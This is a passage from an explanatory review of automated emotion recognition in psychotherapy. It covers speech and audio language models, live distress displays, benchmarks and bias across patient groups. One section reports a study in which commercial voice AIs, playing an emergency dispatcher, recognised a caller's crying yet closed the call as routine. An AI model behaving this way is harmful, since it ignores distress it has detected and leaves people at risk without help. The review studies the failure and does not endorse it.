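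|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.745 | 0.634 |
| Same words in a neutral synthetic voice | 0.041 | 0.386 |

On synthetic speech generated from automatic transcripts, the model's arousal scores became useless, but it kept more than half of its valence score, although it had never received a transcript. The words may contribute more than this result shows, because the transcripts had an error rate of about 35%. When wav2vec 2.0 was frozen and only the final layer was trained, the valence score on this speech fell to 0.015, which shows that the model had learned to use the words during its emotion training.

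The model handled negation crudely. Adding a negation lowered the valence score of neutral sentences. It may also have lowered the score of negative sentences, which "not" ought to raise, though that drop was small enough to be chance. Clips with more negations tended to have slightly lower valence labels in the training data, and the model had apparently learned this as a rule. A patient who says "I'm not frightened any more" might get a lower valence score because of the word "not".

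Using words to judge how someone feels is fine, and therapists do it all the time, but it becomes a problem when staff treat the resulting score as independent evidence from the voice. If a patient says "I'm fine" in a flat tone, the words could raise the valence score while the tone keeps the arousal score low. Together, the scores would then suggest that the patient is calm.

### Audio language models

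The newest method is to ask an audio language model about a recording. Hu and colleagues, who tested ten such models on role-played therapy, describe the usual design. A speech encoder turns the sound into numbers, an adapter converts these into the form a text model uses for words, and the text model writes the answer. Without training a model, a clinic can ask "How distressed does this person sound?" and request reasons for the answer.

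The emotion a speech model reports can depend heavily on the prompt. In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested five prompts on two open models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, using 35 collections of emotional speech. They scored the answers by macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the emotions, here on a scale of 0 to 100. On 11 of the collections, Qwen2-Audio's scores with its best and worst prompts differed by more than 20 points. On one set of acted clips, it scored 66 when asked for the emotion directly and 20 when asked to transcribe the speech first. The actors had spoken the same sentences in every emotion, so a transcript could not help identify the emotion. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may vary less between prompts.

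When tone and words conflict, people often give more weight to the tone, according to research with listeners reviewed in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026). Models tend to give more weight to the words. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025) found that the models it tested relied mainly on what the words meant. In an example from *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), a speaker says in an angry voice that a party is fantastic, and the model's answer is "excitement".

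*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four commercial systems that hold spoken conversations: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. In one scenario, the system played an emergency dispatcher phoning back after a dropped call. The caller cried throughout but insisted that nothing was wrong. The conversations were live, but another model wrote the caller's lines and a synthesizer spoke them. All five human listeners recognized the distress in the opening clip.

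All four systems closed the distressed caller's call as routine in all five runs, as they did with a calm caller. Yet three of the four usually recognized the distress when the researchers played them the opening clip and asked directly. Telling the systems to attend to the caller's voice made them mention the distress more often, but they still closed the call. When also told not to act on the words alone, they kept the line open in only one of 20 runs.

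The numbers are small, and each scenario used a single synthetic voice. Still, a system that correctly labels a crying voice may then respond as if the crying were absent, so a clinic that lets software make decisions needs to test the decisions as well as the labels. Software that only displays a distress score has a task closer to answering the direct question, which most of the systems did well.

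Bartelds and colleagues mention two explanations from earlier work. Developers build these models on text models, whose preference for words may carry over. The speech encoder may also lose vocal detail in its later layers, and the text model may then leave much of the remaining detail unused.

### Acted and spontaneous speech

Much of the research on voice and emotion has used recordings of actors. The table compares three widely used acted collections with MSP-Podcast, as Zhang and colleagues used them.

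| Collection | Speakers | Clips | Emotions | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 91 | 7,442 | 6 | Actors reading set sentences |
| RAVDESS | 24 | 1,440 | 8 | Actors reading set sentences |
| IEMOCAP | 10 | 5,531 | 4 | Actors in scripted and improvised scenes |
| MSP-Podcast | 3,711 | 212,801 | 8 | Podcast conversation |

Collections of acted speech come with labels, and every emotion appears about equally often. But the speakers, like people posing facial expressions, are trying to make the emotion recognizable. Hallmen and colleagues point out that patients in therapy often express emotion subtly or suppress it, and that some clinical disorders flatten it.

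Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio separately on each collection. It averaged 66.0 on acted speech and 40.1 on "in-the-wild" speech, which includes television and podcasts. The gap was wider between CREMA-D and MSP-Podcast, where it scored 91.1 and 29.2. Two conventional systems they list for comparison show a similar gap, scoring 70.6 and 67.6 on CREMA-D but 35.5 and 28.3 on podcasts in Taiwanese Mandarin.

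Most of the difference came from the test material rather than the training data, since the model trained on CREMA-D's actors scored 25.8 on MSP-Podcast, only 3.4 points below the model trained on MSP-Podcast itself. Podcast clips are harder to classify, and they are labeled differently. Acted labels usually record the emotion the speaker meant to convey, while podcast labels record what listeners heard, and listeners often disagree. In the competition data that Lertpetchpun and colleagues used, listeners did not agree on a main emotion for 19% of the training clips. The organizers left such clips out of the test, so the published scores cover only clips whose main emotion listeners agreed on.

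Models also do poorly on collections they weren't trained on. *SETEAB* (2026) trained four models on one collection at a time and tested them on others. The collections were IEMOCAP, RAVDESS, a smaller acted set called SAVEE, and dialogue from a television series. The best model averaged 37.5% accuracy.

Even the scores on acted speech are often too high. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) observe that many researchers split their recordings at random, so the same actors appear in both the training and test data. A model can then score higher by learning how each actor sounds when angry or sad. They retrained seven published models twice, once with shared speakers and once with only new speakers in the test data.

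| Model and collection | Accuracy, shared speakers | Accuracy, new speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0, RAVDESS | 84.7% | 70.8% |
| EmoFormer, RAVDESS | 91.5% | 55.2% |
| EmoFormer, EARS (107 speakers) | 80.4% | 49.6% |

Accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 points across all 21 combinations of model and acted collection. The largest drops were on SAVEE, which has only four speakers, so removing the test speaker leaves very few to train on. Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute the drops mainly to models memorizing speakers. Some of the original researchers had also made altered copies of every clip, such as higher-pitched versions, before splitting the data, so their models could score well by recognizing the recording itself.

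The lower figures are the relevant ones for a clinic, because every new patient is a new speaker. On RAVDESS, EmoFormer beats wav2vec 2.0 when the training and test sets share speakers, but scores more than 15 points below it when they don't. A clinic that relied on the higher figures would therefore buy the system that does worse on new patients.

### A voice app tested on nurses

The Taiwanese voice app that Huang and colleagues tested on 349 nurses combines several of these methods. It describes each recording using a version of wav2vec 2.0 and measured features such as pitch and energy, and a simple classifier converts this description into the app's four percentages. The developer, Bamboo Technology, trained the model first on RAVDESS, then on 13,075 recordings from people in Taiwan. Three counselling psychologists labelled the Taiwanese recordings, and the developer kept only those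 on which at least two agreed. In the developer's own test, the model was right about 70% of the time. The company funded the model's development, though Huang and colleagues say it had no part in their analysis.

The nurses recorded themselves in a quiet room after a shift and filled in the questionnaires as part of the same assessment. The app's scores correlated with the matched questionnaires at 0.41 to 0.47, so each pair of measures shared 17% to 22% of its variation. With 349 people, correlations this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are too weak for a manager or clinician to learn much about any one nurse from the app.

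Other correlations in the study give less support to the app. The nurses also completed a general scale of unpleasant emotions, including anger and fear. Its correlations with the app's anger, fear and sadness scores were only 0.12 to 0.14, so it accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in any of them. Nurses who reported more stress also had slightly lower anger and sadness scores. This may be because the app's scores must total 100%, so a higher fear score means a lower score for at least one other emotion.

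The app's test-retest figures are imprecise because only 30 nurses repeated the test. For fear, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 0.86. The app's scores were also more stable between tests (0.73 to 0.80) than the same nurses' answers about stress (0.60) and pleasant emotions (0.56). This may be because the app partly measures the speaker's usual voice, which Baah-Mensah and Owusu's results suggest such models can do.

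Huang and colleagues did not calculate the app's accuracy on the nurses' recordings, and no listener rated them, so the study can't show how often the app was right. They conclude that the app is not accurate enough for clinical decisions. The correlations may also have come from the nurses' words rather than their tone, since unhappy nurses may have described worse days. Running the app on the same words in a neutral synthetic voice, as in the 2022 experiment, would help to separate the effects of words and tone.

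## Tracking distress during a therapy session

A live system turns a fifty-minute conversation into a number that a therapist can read at a glance. It identifies who is speaking, cuts the sound and video into short windows, scores the patient's face, voice and words in each window, combines the scores, smooths the result and displays it. Each of these steps can change the displayed number even if the patient's distress does not change.

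### Separating the speakers

When one microphone records the whole room, software first groups stretches of speech that sound alike, then decides which group belongs to the patient. This is called diarization, and errors in it affect every later step. For example, if the software mistakes a calm therapist's voice for the patient's, the distress score drops.

PsyCounAssist, Liu and colleagues' tablet system with the colored bar, has a sensible way to tell the client's voice from the counsellor's. It compares each group of speech with stored samples of the counsellor's voice and treats any that don't match as the client's. The clinic can record the counsellor in advance and needs no voice sample from a new client, but the system might mistake an interpreter or a partner in the room for the client.

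Telling the patient from the therapist is easier in a finished recording. Hallmen and colleagues used reference clips of speech to match each group of speech segments to one or the other, and they note that a system used in practice would need a fully automatic method. Hu and colleagues used a language model to identify the therapist from the transcripts. A live system would have to do the same within the first few minutes, from much less text. Video calls avoid most of the problem if the software can record each person's audio separately.

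### Windows and smoothing

Analyzing a longer window of voice or video provides more evidence for each prediction but delays the result. Hallmen and colleagues used two-second windows in some of their models. PsyCounAssist computes a prediction in less than a second but updates its display only about once a minute.

Scores from single windows jump around, because one cough or loud word can change them. A common remedy is to blend each new score with the previous smoothed one:

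*s*(*t*) = *a*·*x*(*t*) + (1 − *a*)·*s*(*t* − 1)

Here *x*(*t*) is the score from the latest window, *s*(*t* − 1) is the number already on the screen, and *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the latest window. After *n* windows, the display reflects a fraction 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ of a sudden, lasting change. Suppose the windows are 10 seconds long, *a* is 0.2, and a patient's score jumps from 2 to 4 and stays there.

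| Time since the change | Share of the change visible | Number on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20% | 2.4 |
| 20 seconds | 36% | 2.7 |
| 30 seconds | 49% | 3.0 |
| 50 seconds | 67% | 3.3 |
| 100 seconds | 89% | 3.8 |

After 50 seconds, the display still leaves out a third of a change in distress, and the patient may have moved to another subject. The display shows even less of a brief event. A sob that raises the score from 2 to 5 for a single window would raise the display only to 2.6, after which it would fall back.

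In return, the display is steadier. If the errors in successive windows are unrelated, smoothing multiplies their typical size by the square root of *a* / (2 − *a*), which is one third when *a* is 0.2. With *a* set to 0.5, the display would show 97% of the change after 50 seconds, but the errors would shrink only to 58% of their original size. Smoothing does not reduce persistent errors, such as those from a badly placed lamp or a face that looks sad at rest.

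Hallmen and colleagues tried a simpler kind of smoothing, a moving average, over periods from a single video frame to about 17 minutes. They averaged only over past frames, so a live system could do the same. Across nine questionnaire scores, an eight-second average worked best, but its mean correlation of .343 was barely above the .341 without smoothing. Depression estimates were best with an average of about a minute. Estimates of overall symptom distress were best with 17 minutes, which is too slow to help a therapist decide whether to ask a question again.

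### Combining face, voice and words

Software can combine the channels early or late. In early combination, it puts the measurements from face, voice and words into one long list and gives the list to a single model. In late combination, a separate model scores each channel, and the system then takes a weighted sum:

combined score = *w*₁ × face + *w*₂ × voice + *w*₃ × words, where the weights add up to 1

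If a patient says "I'm fine" in a strained voice, a system might score the words 1, the voice 4 and the face 2. With respective weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the combined score is 0.3 + 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.5, which suggests mild unease. This score hides the conflict between the words and the voice, which is probably what the therapist would most want to know about. A model that combines the channels early can learn what calm words in a strained voice mean, but it needs many examples, which few clinics have. Showing the channels separately would also preserve the conflict, but would make the screen busier.

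Late combination works better when a channel drops out, because the system can leave that channel out and rescale the remaining weights. However, rescaling can itself change the score. If the same patient covers their face, the score rises slightly to (1.6 + 0.3) / 0.7, or 2.7, even though the voice and words haven't changed.

Adding a channel also adds cost and intrusion, so a clinic should ask what it contributes. The review *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions* (Guan and Yin, 2026) recommends comparing any combined system with versions that use only sound, only text or only video.

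### How PsyCounAssist combines its signals

PsyCounAssist combines the outputs of a speech model and a model of the client's pulse, which it measures with a wristband. It does not use a camera. The speech model's output gets a weight of 0.7 when the sound is good and 0.3 when it is noisy. The table applies this rule to made-up probabilities.

| | Sad | Neutral | Positive | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
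| Speech model | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | |
| Pulse model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| Combined, good sound | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.10 | Neutral |
| Combined, noisy sound | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | Sad |

With these numbers, switching on a fan could turn the bar from green to blue. Taking off the wristband could do the same, even if the voice didn't change, because the rule that turns almost every "neutral" into "sad" applies only when speech is the system's only input.

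When using the wristband alone, the system keeps a running score that goes up when skin conductance, a measure of sweating, rises sharply and goes down when conductance falls sharply. It labels a high score "positive" and a low one "sad". But sweating reflects arousal, and fear causes it as readily as excitement does, so a client who began to panic could be labelled "positive" and turn the bar yellow. The paper also describes deriving skin conductance from the pulse sensor, which uses light to detect changes in blood volume and does not measure sweat.

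In the pilot on 30 volunteers, the best pulse model distinguished sad clips from relaxing ones with 96% accuracy, while another standard method got 55% on the same data. Liu and colleagues don't say whether readings from the same volunteer appeared in both the training and test data. If they did, the best model may have done well partly by recognizing people it had already seen. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the system in a formal clinical setting. A clinic would also have to choose the threshold for its pop-up alerts, but changing the threshold can't correct a misleading score.

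### CBT-Audio: rating distress turn by turn

CBT-Audio tests whether models can rate distress from one turn of speech to the next, as a live display would need to do. Hu and colleagues built it from about 20 hours of educational YouTube videos, 96 in total, that demonstrate cognitive behavioural therapy, a widely used talking treatment. The videos contain no real patients. The researchers extracted 1,802 turns spoken by the people playing patients, with a median length of 9.8 seconds.

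The researchers derived the reference labels from an audio model's descriptions of each turn. They had also asked the model for a number directly, but its answers clustered at the lowest level of distress, so they chose the descriptions, which spread the labels across the scale. A wider spread makes it easier to tell good models from bad ones, but it doesn't make the labels more accurate, since most of the role-played patients may really have sounded calm.

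The five experts who checked the labels had low overall agreement (an alpha of 0.439), and any two of them gave the same score to only half of the clips on average. Their median rating differed from the machine label by an average of 0.856 points.

Hu and colleagues tested ten open models, which a clinic could run on its own computers without sending recordings elsewhere. Each model rated every turn from the sound alone, from the transcript alone, and from both together. The table gives the average error in points for four of the models.

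| Model | Sound only | Transcript only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.824 | 0.746 | 0.720 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.785 | 0.873 | 0.813 |
| Kimi-Audio | 1.062 | 1.133 | 0.987 |
| SALMONN | 1.606 | 1.585 | 1.601 |

None of the three conditions isolates tone of voice, because a recording also contains the words spoken. In every condition, the models also received a transcript of the three preceding turns.

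Adding audio to the transcript reduced the error in eight of the ten models, and the reduction was statistically significant in four of them. The gains were too small for a therapist to notice on an average turn. The error fell by 0.026 points for Gemma, the best model, and by 0.146 for Kimi-Audio, which gained the most.

Sound may matter more on the few turns where voice and words don't match. In one clip, a patient says "I don't really see the point anymore" in a near-tearful voice, and the label is 5. Two of the three best models rated the clip 3 from the transcript and 4 when they also had the sound. Sound can also mislead. Another patient says "I feel proud" at the end of a difficult exercise, and the label is 1, but all three models rated the clip 3 from the sound alone. They probably detected the arousal in the voice but not that the feeling was pleasant.

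The best error was 0.720. If the labels were spread evenly from 1 to 5, a program that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2, and four of the ten models hardly improved on that, with best errors of about 1.1. Gemma clearly did better, and its answers were also closer to the machine labels than the experts' consensus was, although the experts rated only 194 of the clips. Gemma may simply share some of the labelling model's biases, so this doesn't show that it judges distress better than experts do. The ten models ranked much the same on the experts' clips as on the full collection, so CBT-Audio is probably better for choosing between models than for showing how accurate any of them is.

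Hu and colleagues also report that 90% of Gemma's answers fell within one level of the label, the same lenient measure used in the experts' check. If the labels were evenly spread, random guessing would meet this standard 52% of the time, and always answering 3 would meet it 60% of the time. One-level errors can also mislead a therapist watching a live display. If a patient's distress rises from 2 to 4 and the software outputs 3 both times, each answer is within one level, but the therapist sees no change. The display could also climb from 2 to 4 while the patient stayed at 3 throughout.

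The scores also pool turns from all 96 recordings, so a model could do fairly well by rating the more distressed characters high and the calmer ones low, without tracking how their distress changes during a session.

### Real sessions: from faces to questionnaires

The 2022 validation of NOVA, the face-analysis software that Terhürne and colleagues applied to outpatient therapy, measured how well the software follows a patient through a session. Human coders watched the recordings and continuously rated valence and arousal. For each session, the researchers correlated the software's curve with the coders' curve. These correlations averaged 0.37 for valence and 0.44 for arousal in the test sample of 50 patients.

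On the sessions used for training, the same model reached only 0.26 and 0.38. Models normally do better on their training data, so this suggests that the figures depend a good deal on which patients were sampled. Models that used posture and movement instead of the face were almost useless for valence.

The software's average valence for a session also correlated weakly (−0.18 to −0.23) with the therapist's ratings of the patient's sadness, shame and anxiety, accounting for about 3% to 5% of the variation in those ratings. Its scores had no significant correlation with the patients' own ratings, so where it disagreed with the therapist, there is little reason to assume it had picked up something the therapist missed.

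Hallmen and colleagues extended this work by adding the patients' voices and words, using 106 of the coded sessions, from 88 patients. They tried to estimate nine questionnaire scores. Three covered symptoms (overall distress, depression and anxiety), two covered general well-being, and four covered pleasant and unpleasant emotions during the session, as rated by the patient and by the therapist. The researchers call this outcome prediction, but patients filled in the symptom and well-being questionnaires before the session began, so the software was estimating scores the clinic already had.

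The method closest to a live display did worst. It first estimated valence and arousal in two-second windows, then used a second deep-learning model to convert those estimates into questionnaire scores. The best first-stage estimates had a correlation of about .25 with the human coders' ratings, but the correlation for the best final estimates averaged only .078. Hallmen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of sessions. After they set some aside for testing and tuning, about 70 remained for training, too few for a model to learn how changes in emotion over a session relate to a questionnaire score.

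Ignoring the order of the measurements within the session worked better. The researchers calculated the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and median of each measurement of the face, voice and words, then gave these summaries to simple statistical models. The square of each correlation is roughly the share of the variation in questionnaire scores that the method explained.

| Method | Average correlation | Variation explained |
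|---|---|---|
| Two-stage deep learning | .078 | 0.6% |
| Single-stage deep learning | .222 | 4.9% |
| Simple models, one configuration for all nine scores | .281 | 7.9% |
| Simple models, best configuration for each score | .406 | 16.5% |

The headline result in the last row is probably too optimistic. Hallmen and colleagues trained about 380,000 combinations of model, measurements, smoothing and part of the session, then picked the best for each questionnaire using the same 106 sessions. With that many attempts, some combinations will fit well by luck. They acknowledge this risk and say that only a test on other patients can show whether the results hold. The .281 is a better guide to what a clinic could expect, though it comes from the same sessions and may also be somewhat high.

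Suppose patients' questionnaire scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Guessing the average for every patient would give a typical error of 10 points. A model whose predictions correlate with the scores at .281 would reduce that error to about 9.6 points, and one with a correlation of .406 would reduce it to about 9.1. Filling in the questionnaire takes the patient a few minutes and gives the actual score.

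The words contributed the most. With the best configuration for each score, the transcript alone reached .313, transcript and sound .337, transcript and video .392, and all three .406. A clinic that kept only transcripts would lose some accuracy but would not need to film anyone. Sentio University's *New Sentio Collaboration Study* also reports that an ordinary open-source language model produced useful measurements of distress from only the transcripts of 751 telehealth sessions.

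None of this shows that software can follow a patient's distress from minute to minute. The simple models used summaries that ignore the order of events, so a session that began in tears and ended calmly could produce the same summary as one that went the other way. Most patients also contributed only one session, so the researchers couldn't separate people who are always distressed from people who were having a worse day than usual. Therapists mostly need help recognizing the latter.

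Newer models may handle the order of events better. In *Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Contextual Analysis in Therapy Sessions*, Jafri, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave a video language model each clip of the patient with its transcript, the preceding conversation and rough emotion labels from other software. For each clip, the model produced an emotion label, an explanation of the cues it had used and a confidence estimate, and the system arranged these in a timeline. This would let a therapist check the reasons as well as the score. The results so far are preliminary and come from recordings.

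### Does live feedback help?

Even an accurate score is worth displaying only if it helps therapists do their work better. No published trial appears to have tested whether live emotion feedback from the face or voice changes what therapists do or how their patients do, although Illinois has already banned emotion detection in therapy. In an October 2026 review, Guan and Yin describe a gap between benchmark scores and clinical usefulness, and call for trials to test whether facial analysis adds anything to a questionnaire and the information a clinician already has. Bar-Ilan University's *Real-time feedback for therapists* describes a system that would relate the patient's changing state to the therapist's actions and their immediate effects, but the laboratory is still building it.

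The closest evidence on patients comes from feedback that therapists received after sessions. Malins, Figueredo and colleagues (2026), in *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice*, gave nine therapists automated predictions of how their clients would do, based on session recordings, along with training and practice in their weaker skills. The program took 32 hours over ten weeks, and the therapists' skills improved. For depression, 61% of clients reported reliable improvement, up from 58% of the same therapists' clients in the previous ten weeks. For anxiety, the share rose from 65% to 75%. Neither change was statistically significant. The study had no control group, and the effect of the feedback can't be separated from that of the practice. Few clients agreed to the automated analysis, mainly because they distrusted AI.

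Some studies have shown clinicians live information, but not estimates of the patient's emotions. *ReflectLive*, a system for video consultations, showed clinicians their own behavior, such as where they were looking and how much they talked. The ten clinicians who tried it became more aware of their gaze and did not find the display too distracting, according to *Exploring a Real-time Feedback Display of Non-Verbal Cues in Online Work Meetings* (2026).

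In *Lessons learned from a multimodal sensor-based eHealth approach*, therapists who treated children with obsessive-compulsive disorder had a more mixed experience with live heart-rate and eye-tracking data. They welcomed the data and used them in the sessions, but sometimes struggled to watch the readings while marking events during the exercises. Technical problems delayed some sessions. A therapist who is looking at a screen may miss the patient cues that the software is meant to detect.

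Live signals can sometimes reveal what a patient hides. *Interpersonal Biofeedback in Psychodynamic Psychotherapy* describes a case in which skin conductance alerted a therapist to severe anxiety in a patient who seemed calm. One case can't show how often this happens, or how often such a reading would lead a therapist to suspect anxiety that isn't there. *Study protocol for a randomized clinical pilot trial investigating feasibility and efficacy* describes a trial that should provide better evidence on body signals. In it, patients who hear voices confront a virtual character while they and their therapists receive live feedback on the patient's heart rate.

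A trial of emotion feedback would need to separate the effect of the score from the effect of having a display. Any pop-up might prompt a therapist to ask "Are you sure?", and the question might help even if the software was wrong. Researchers could randomly assign sessions to a working display, a display that shows another patient's scores, or no display. If the first two had the same effect, a timer that prompted the therapist to check in would work as well as the software.

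Large trials of feedback to therapists are feasible. *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* describes a 538-patient trial of a system that recommends treatment strategies and warns therapists when a patient is not progressing as expected. The system does not use emotion recognition. Patients improved by about 0.3 standard deviations more when their therapists followed the recommended strategy in the first ten sessions. The trial did not randomize which therapists followed the advice, so some of that difference may reflect the therapists or patients involved. The benefit of the feedback also depended on how useful therapists thought it was, which could be a problem for an emotion display that often contradicts what they see and hear.

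## How accuracy varies between patients and settings

A system's published accuracy is an average over the people it was tested on, and it may work much worse for some of a clinic's patients. In the invented example below, a system screens 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are distressed. Group A resembles the people in the training data, and group B does not.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
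| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Distressed patients | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Distressed patients flagged | 153 | 8 | 161 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 40% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 80% | 88.1% |

The system misses 12 of the 20 distressed patients in group B, but overall sensitivity is still 80.5% because the group is so small. Reporting accuracy separately for group B would still hide most of the problem, because that figure depends mainly on the 80 patients who aren't distressed.

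Accuracy can differ between patients because the software has trouble finding some faces or transcribing some voices, because the reference labels are biased, or because people express emotion differently. More varied recordings can help with detection, but they won't correct biased labels. If an illness means a patient's expressions no longer reflect their feelings, better software may not help.

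### Skin tone, sex, age and language

Much of the early evidence on bias came from sex classification rather than emotion recognition. In 2018, the *Gender Shades* study found that commercial programs misclassified the sex of 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025), in *TrustSkin*, tested a small emotion recognition model on AffectNet, a large collection of photographs from the web, and found that recall differed between skin-tone groups by up to 0.11.

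The test had too few pictures of dark-skinned people for that gap to show whether the model did worse on dark skin. Only 52 of the 2,864 pictures showed dark skin, or six or seven per emotion. Averaged over the eight emotions, recall was highest for the dark-skinned group, at 0.50, compared with 0.41 for light skin and 0.39 for medium. But recall for anger in the dark-skinned group was 0.14 or 0.67, depending on which of two formulas the researchers used to measure skin tone.

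In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) ran two models on FairFace, a collection of photographs with a relatively even mix of races, as judged by observers. They then checked what people were doing in the pictures that the models had labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous.

| Observed race | Smiling | Neutral | Neither |
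|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 43.9% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 27.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 20.7% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 16.6% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 15.8% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 10.9% |

Only the pictures in the last column could have been correctly labelled negative. The models were therefore wrong about at least 56% of the White faces they labelled negative and at least 84% of the Black ones. In a clinic, such an error could make a calm patient look distressed or hostile.

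These percentages also depend on what share of each group really looked unhappy. If a smaller share of the Black people in FairFace looked unhappy, a larger share of the negative labels on Black faces would be wrong even if the models treated every face alike. To separate this effect from bias in the models, researchers would need to know what share of each group's smiling and neutral faces received a negative label.

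The models may have learned some of this bias from people. Khan and Stinson cite research showing that people judge faces more negatively when they see the person as belonging to another race, and that Black children are more likely than white children to be seen as angry at school. If raters made the same mistake when they labelled training pictures, the software would learn it, and a test using their labels would not detect it. Khan and Stinson couldn't check for this, because only 4% of the training pictures they sampled showed the darkest skin tones.

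More balanced data might help everyone. In *Biased Heritage* (2025), researchers deliberately skewed the training data of face models, which made the models less accurate overall as well as biased. *Biased Heritage* treats this as evidence against an assumed trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Cabanas and colleagues tried to make up for missing groups by augmenting the data they had, but this did not make their model fairer, so developers probably need pictures of more people.

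The evidence on age is mixed. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) compared several face models and found that race was the largest source of bias and age generally the smallest. *AI revolution in healthcare and medicine and the (re-)emergence of inequalities* describes an earlier analysis in which emotion software was least accurate on older adults. Both findings could be right if the newer test included few very old people. *Characteristic Facial Expressions During Visual Fixation in Japanese Older Adults* notes that older faces remain underrepresented and that dental problems can affect measurements of the mouth.

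When models recognize emotion from voices, the gap in accuracy between men and women varies in size and direction with the emotion. One model in *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) scored 64 on women's anger and 48 on men's, but 52 on women's sadness and 65 on men's. Averaging the two emotions would make the model look almost equally accurate for men and women. Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, also found signs of gender bias in two widely used speech models, HuBERT and WavLM, after training them on acted speech. Tests for depression can also work less well for one gender. Lombardo, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease*, review a voice test for older people that had a sensitivity of 0.95 in men and 0.73 in women.

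Accent and dialect matter most when a system uses words. *CO-VADA* (2025) reviews evidence that speech systems make more errors with some accents, with children and elderly people, and with disordered speech. Much of that evidence concerns transcription, but a wrong transcript can also produce a wrong valence score. Expression itself can also differ between cultures. For example, Americans and Japanese people differ in how strongly they move their faces.

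Collecting more representative speech is difficult. Nejat, Bachman and colleagues (2025), in *Who Makes It Through the Funnel?*, followed 5,846 neurology patients whom a US hospital had invited to record speech for training AI. Of these patients, 93.7% were white, and only 7.1% finished. Those who finished were older and lived in slightly less deprived areas than those who did not.

Targeted recruitment can reach people whom general invitations miss. Spens, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients*, contacted 246 older Black patients in New York, of whom 60 completed a recorded assessment at home. Patients who declined tended to have more disruptive pain and to take more medicines. A speech collection can include the intended ethnic groups and still lack the sickest patients, whose illness and medication may affect their voices.

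### Illness and medication

Software trained on healthy people learns that a still face usually means calm, and that slow, quiet, monotonous speech usually means sadness. Several illnesses produce the same signs for other reasons, so the software can rate someone who is upset as calm, or someone who isn't sad as sad.

In people with schizophrenia, the more likely error is mistaking a flat face for calm. For *Facial expressions and emotional experience during social interaction in autism and schizophrenia*, Ivančík, Čavojská and colleagues (2026) filmed people chatting for three minutes with a research assistant, as if meeting a classmate on a language course. They analyzed the recordings afterwards with FaceReader, which scored neutral expression from 0 to 1. The 38 people with schizophrenia averaged 0.61, and the 39 people with neither schizophrenia nor autism averaged 0.46.

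The two groups did not differ significantly in the pleasant or unpleasant emotions they reported afterwards. Among the people with schizophrenia, facial scores were not significantly related to reported feelings. The conversation was friendly, so the study can't show how often the software would miss severe distress. It does show that a neutral score is weak evidence that a patient with schizophrenia feels neutral.

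A clinic can't tell from a diagnosis alone whose face will be hard to interpret. Only about 30% of people with schizophrenia have blunted affect, a marked reduction in expression, according to *Computerized assessments of emotional expression and emotional reactivity predict negative symptoms*. Even for these patients, the software may measure facial movement correctly. In *Subtle impairments of facial emotion expressions in individuals at ultra-high risk*, a study of people at high risk of psychosis, automated measures of facial movement agreed well with clinicians' ratings of expression. The software is more likely to go wrong when it infers from a patient's limited facial movement that they feel little emotion.

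Ivančík and colleagues found that the facial expressions of 16 autistic adults did not differ significantly from those of a comparison group, although the autistic adults reported fewer pleasant feelings. Those who felt better also tended to show more pleasant expressions, with a correlation of 0.52. This suggests that facial expressions can indicate how some autistic people feel, but the group was small, young and verbally able. The researchers also made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so the correlation could be due to chance.

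In depression, the voice can sound sad for as long as the illness lasts. Lombardo and colleagues describe a model that estimated how likely 82 people were to sound sad in recorded interviews. It gave a probability of 0.70 for people with depression, 0.25 for people in remission and 0.23 for healthy people. The estimates were imprecise, and a randomly chosen patient would score higher than a randomly chosen healthy person only 71% of the time. If the pattern holds, a depressed patient's sadness score may be high throughout a session, even when the topic is not upsetting. Because depression can also reduce facial expression, software might detect calm in a patient's face and sadness in their voice.

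*Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease* reports that up to 92% of patients with Parkinson's disease have reduced facial movement, which can begin years before diagnosis. According to *Motor symptoms of Parkinson's disease*, patients' smiles become smaller and slower, and they often struggle to produce an expression that matches what they feel.

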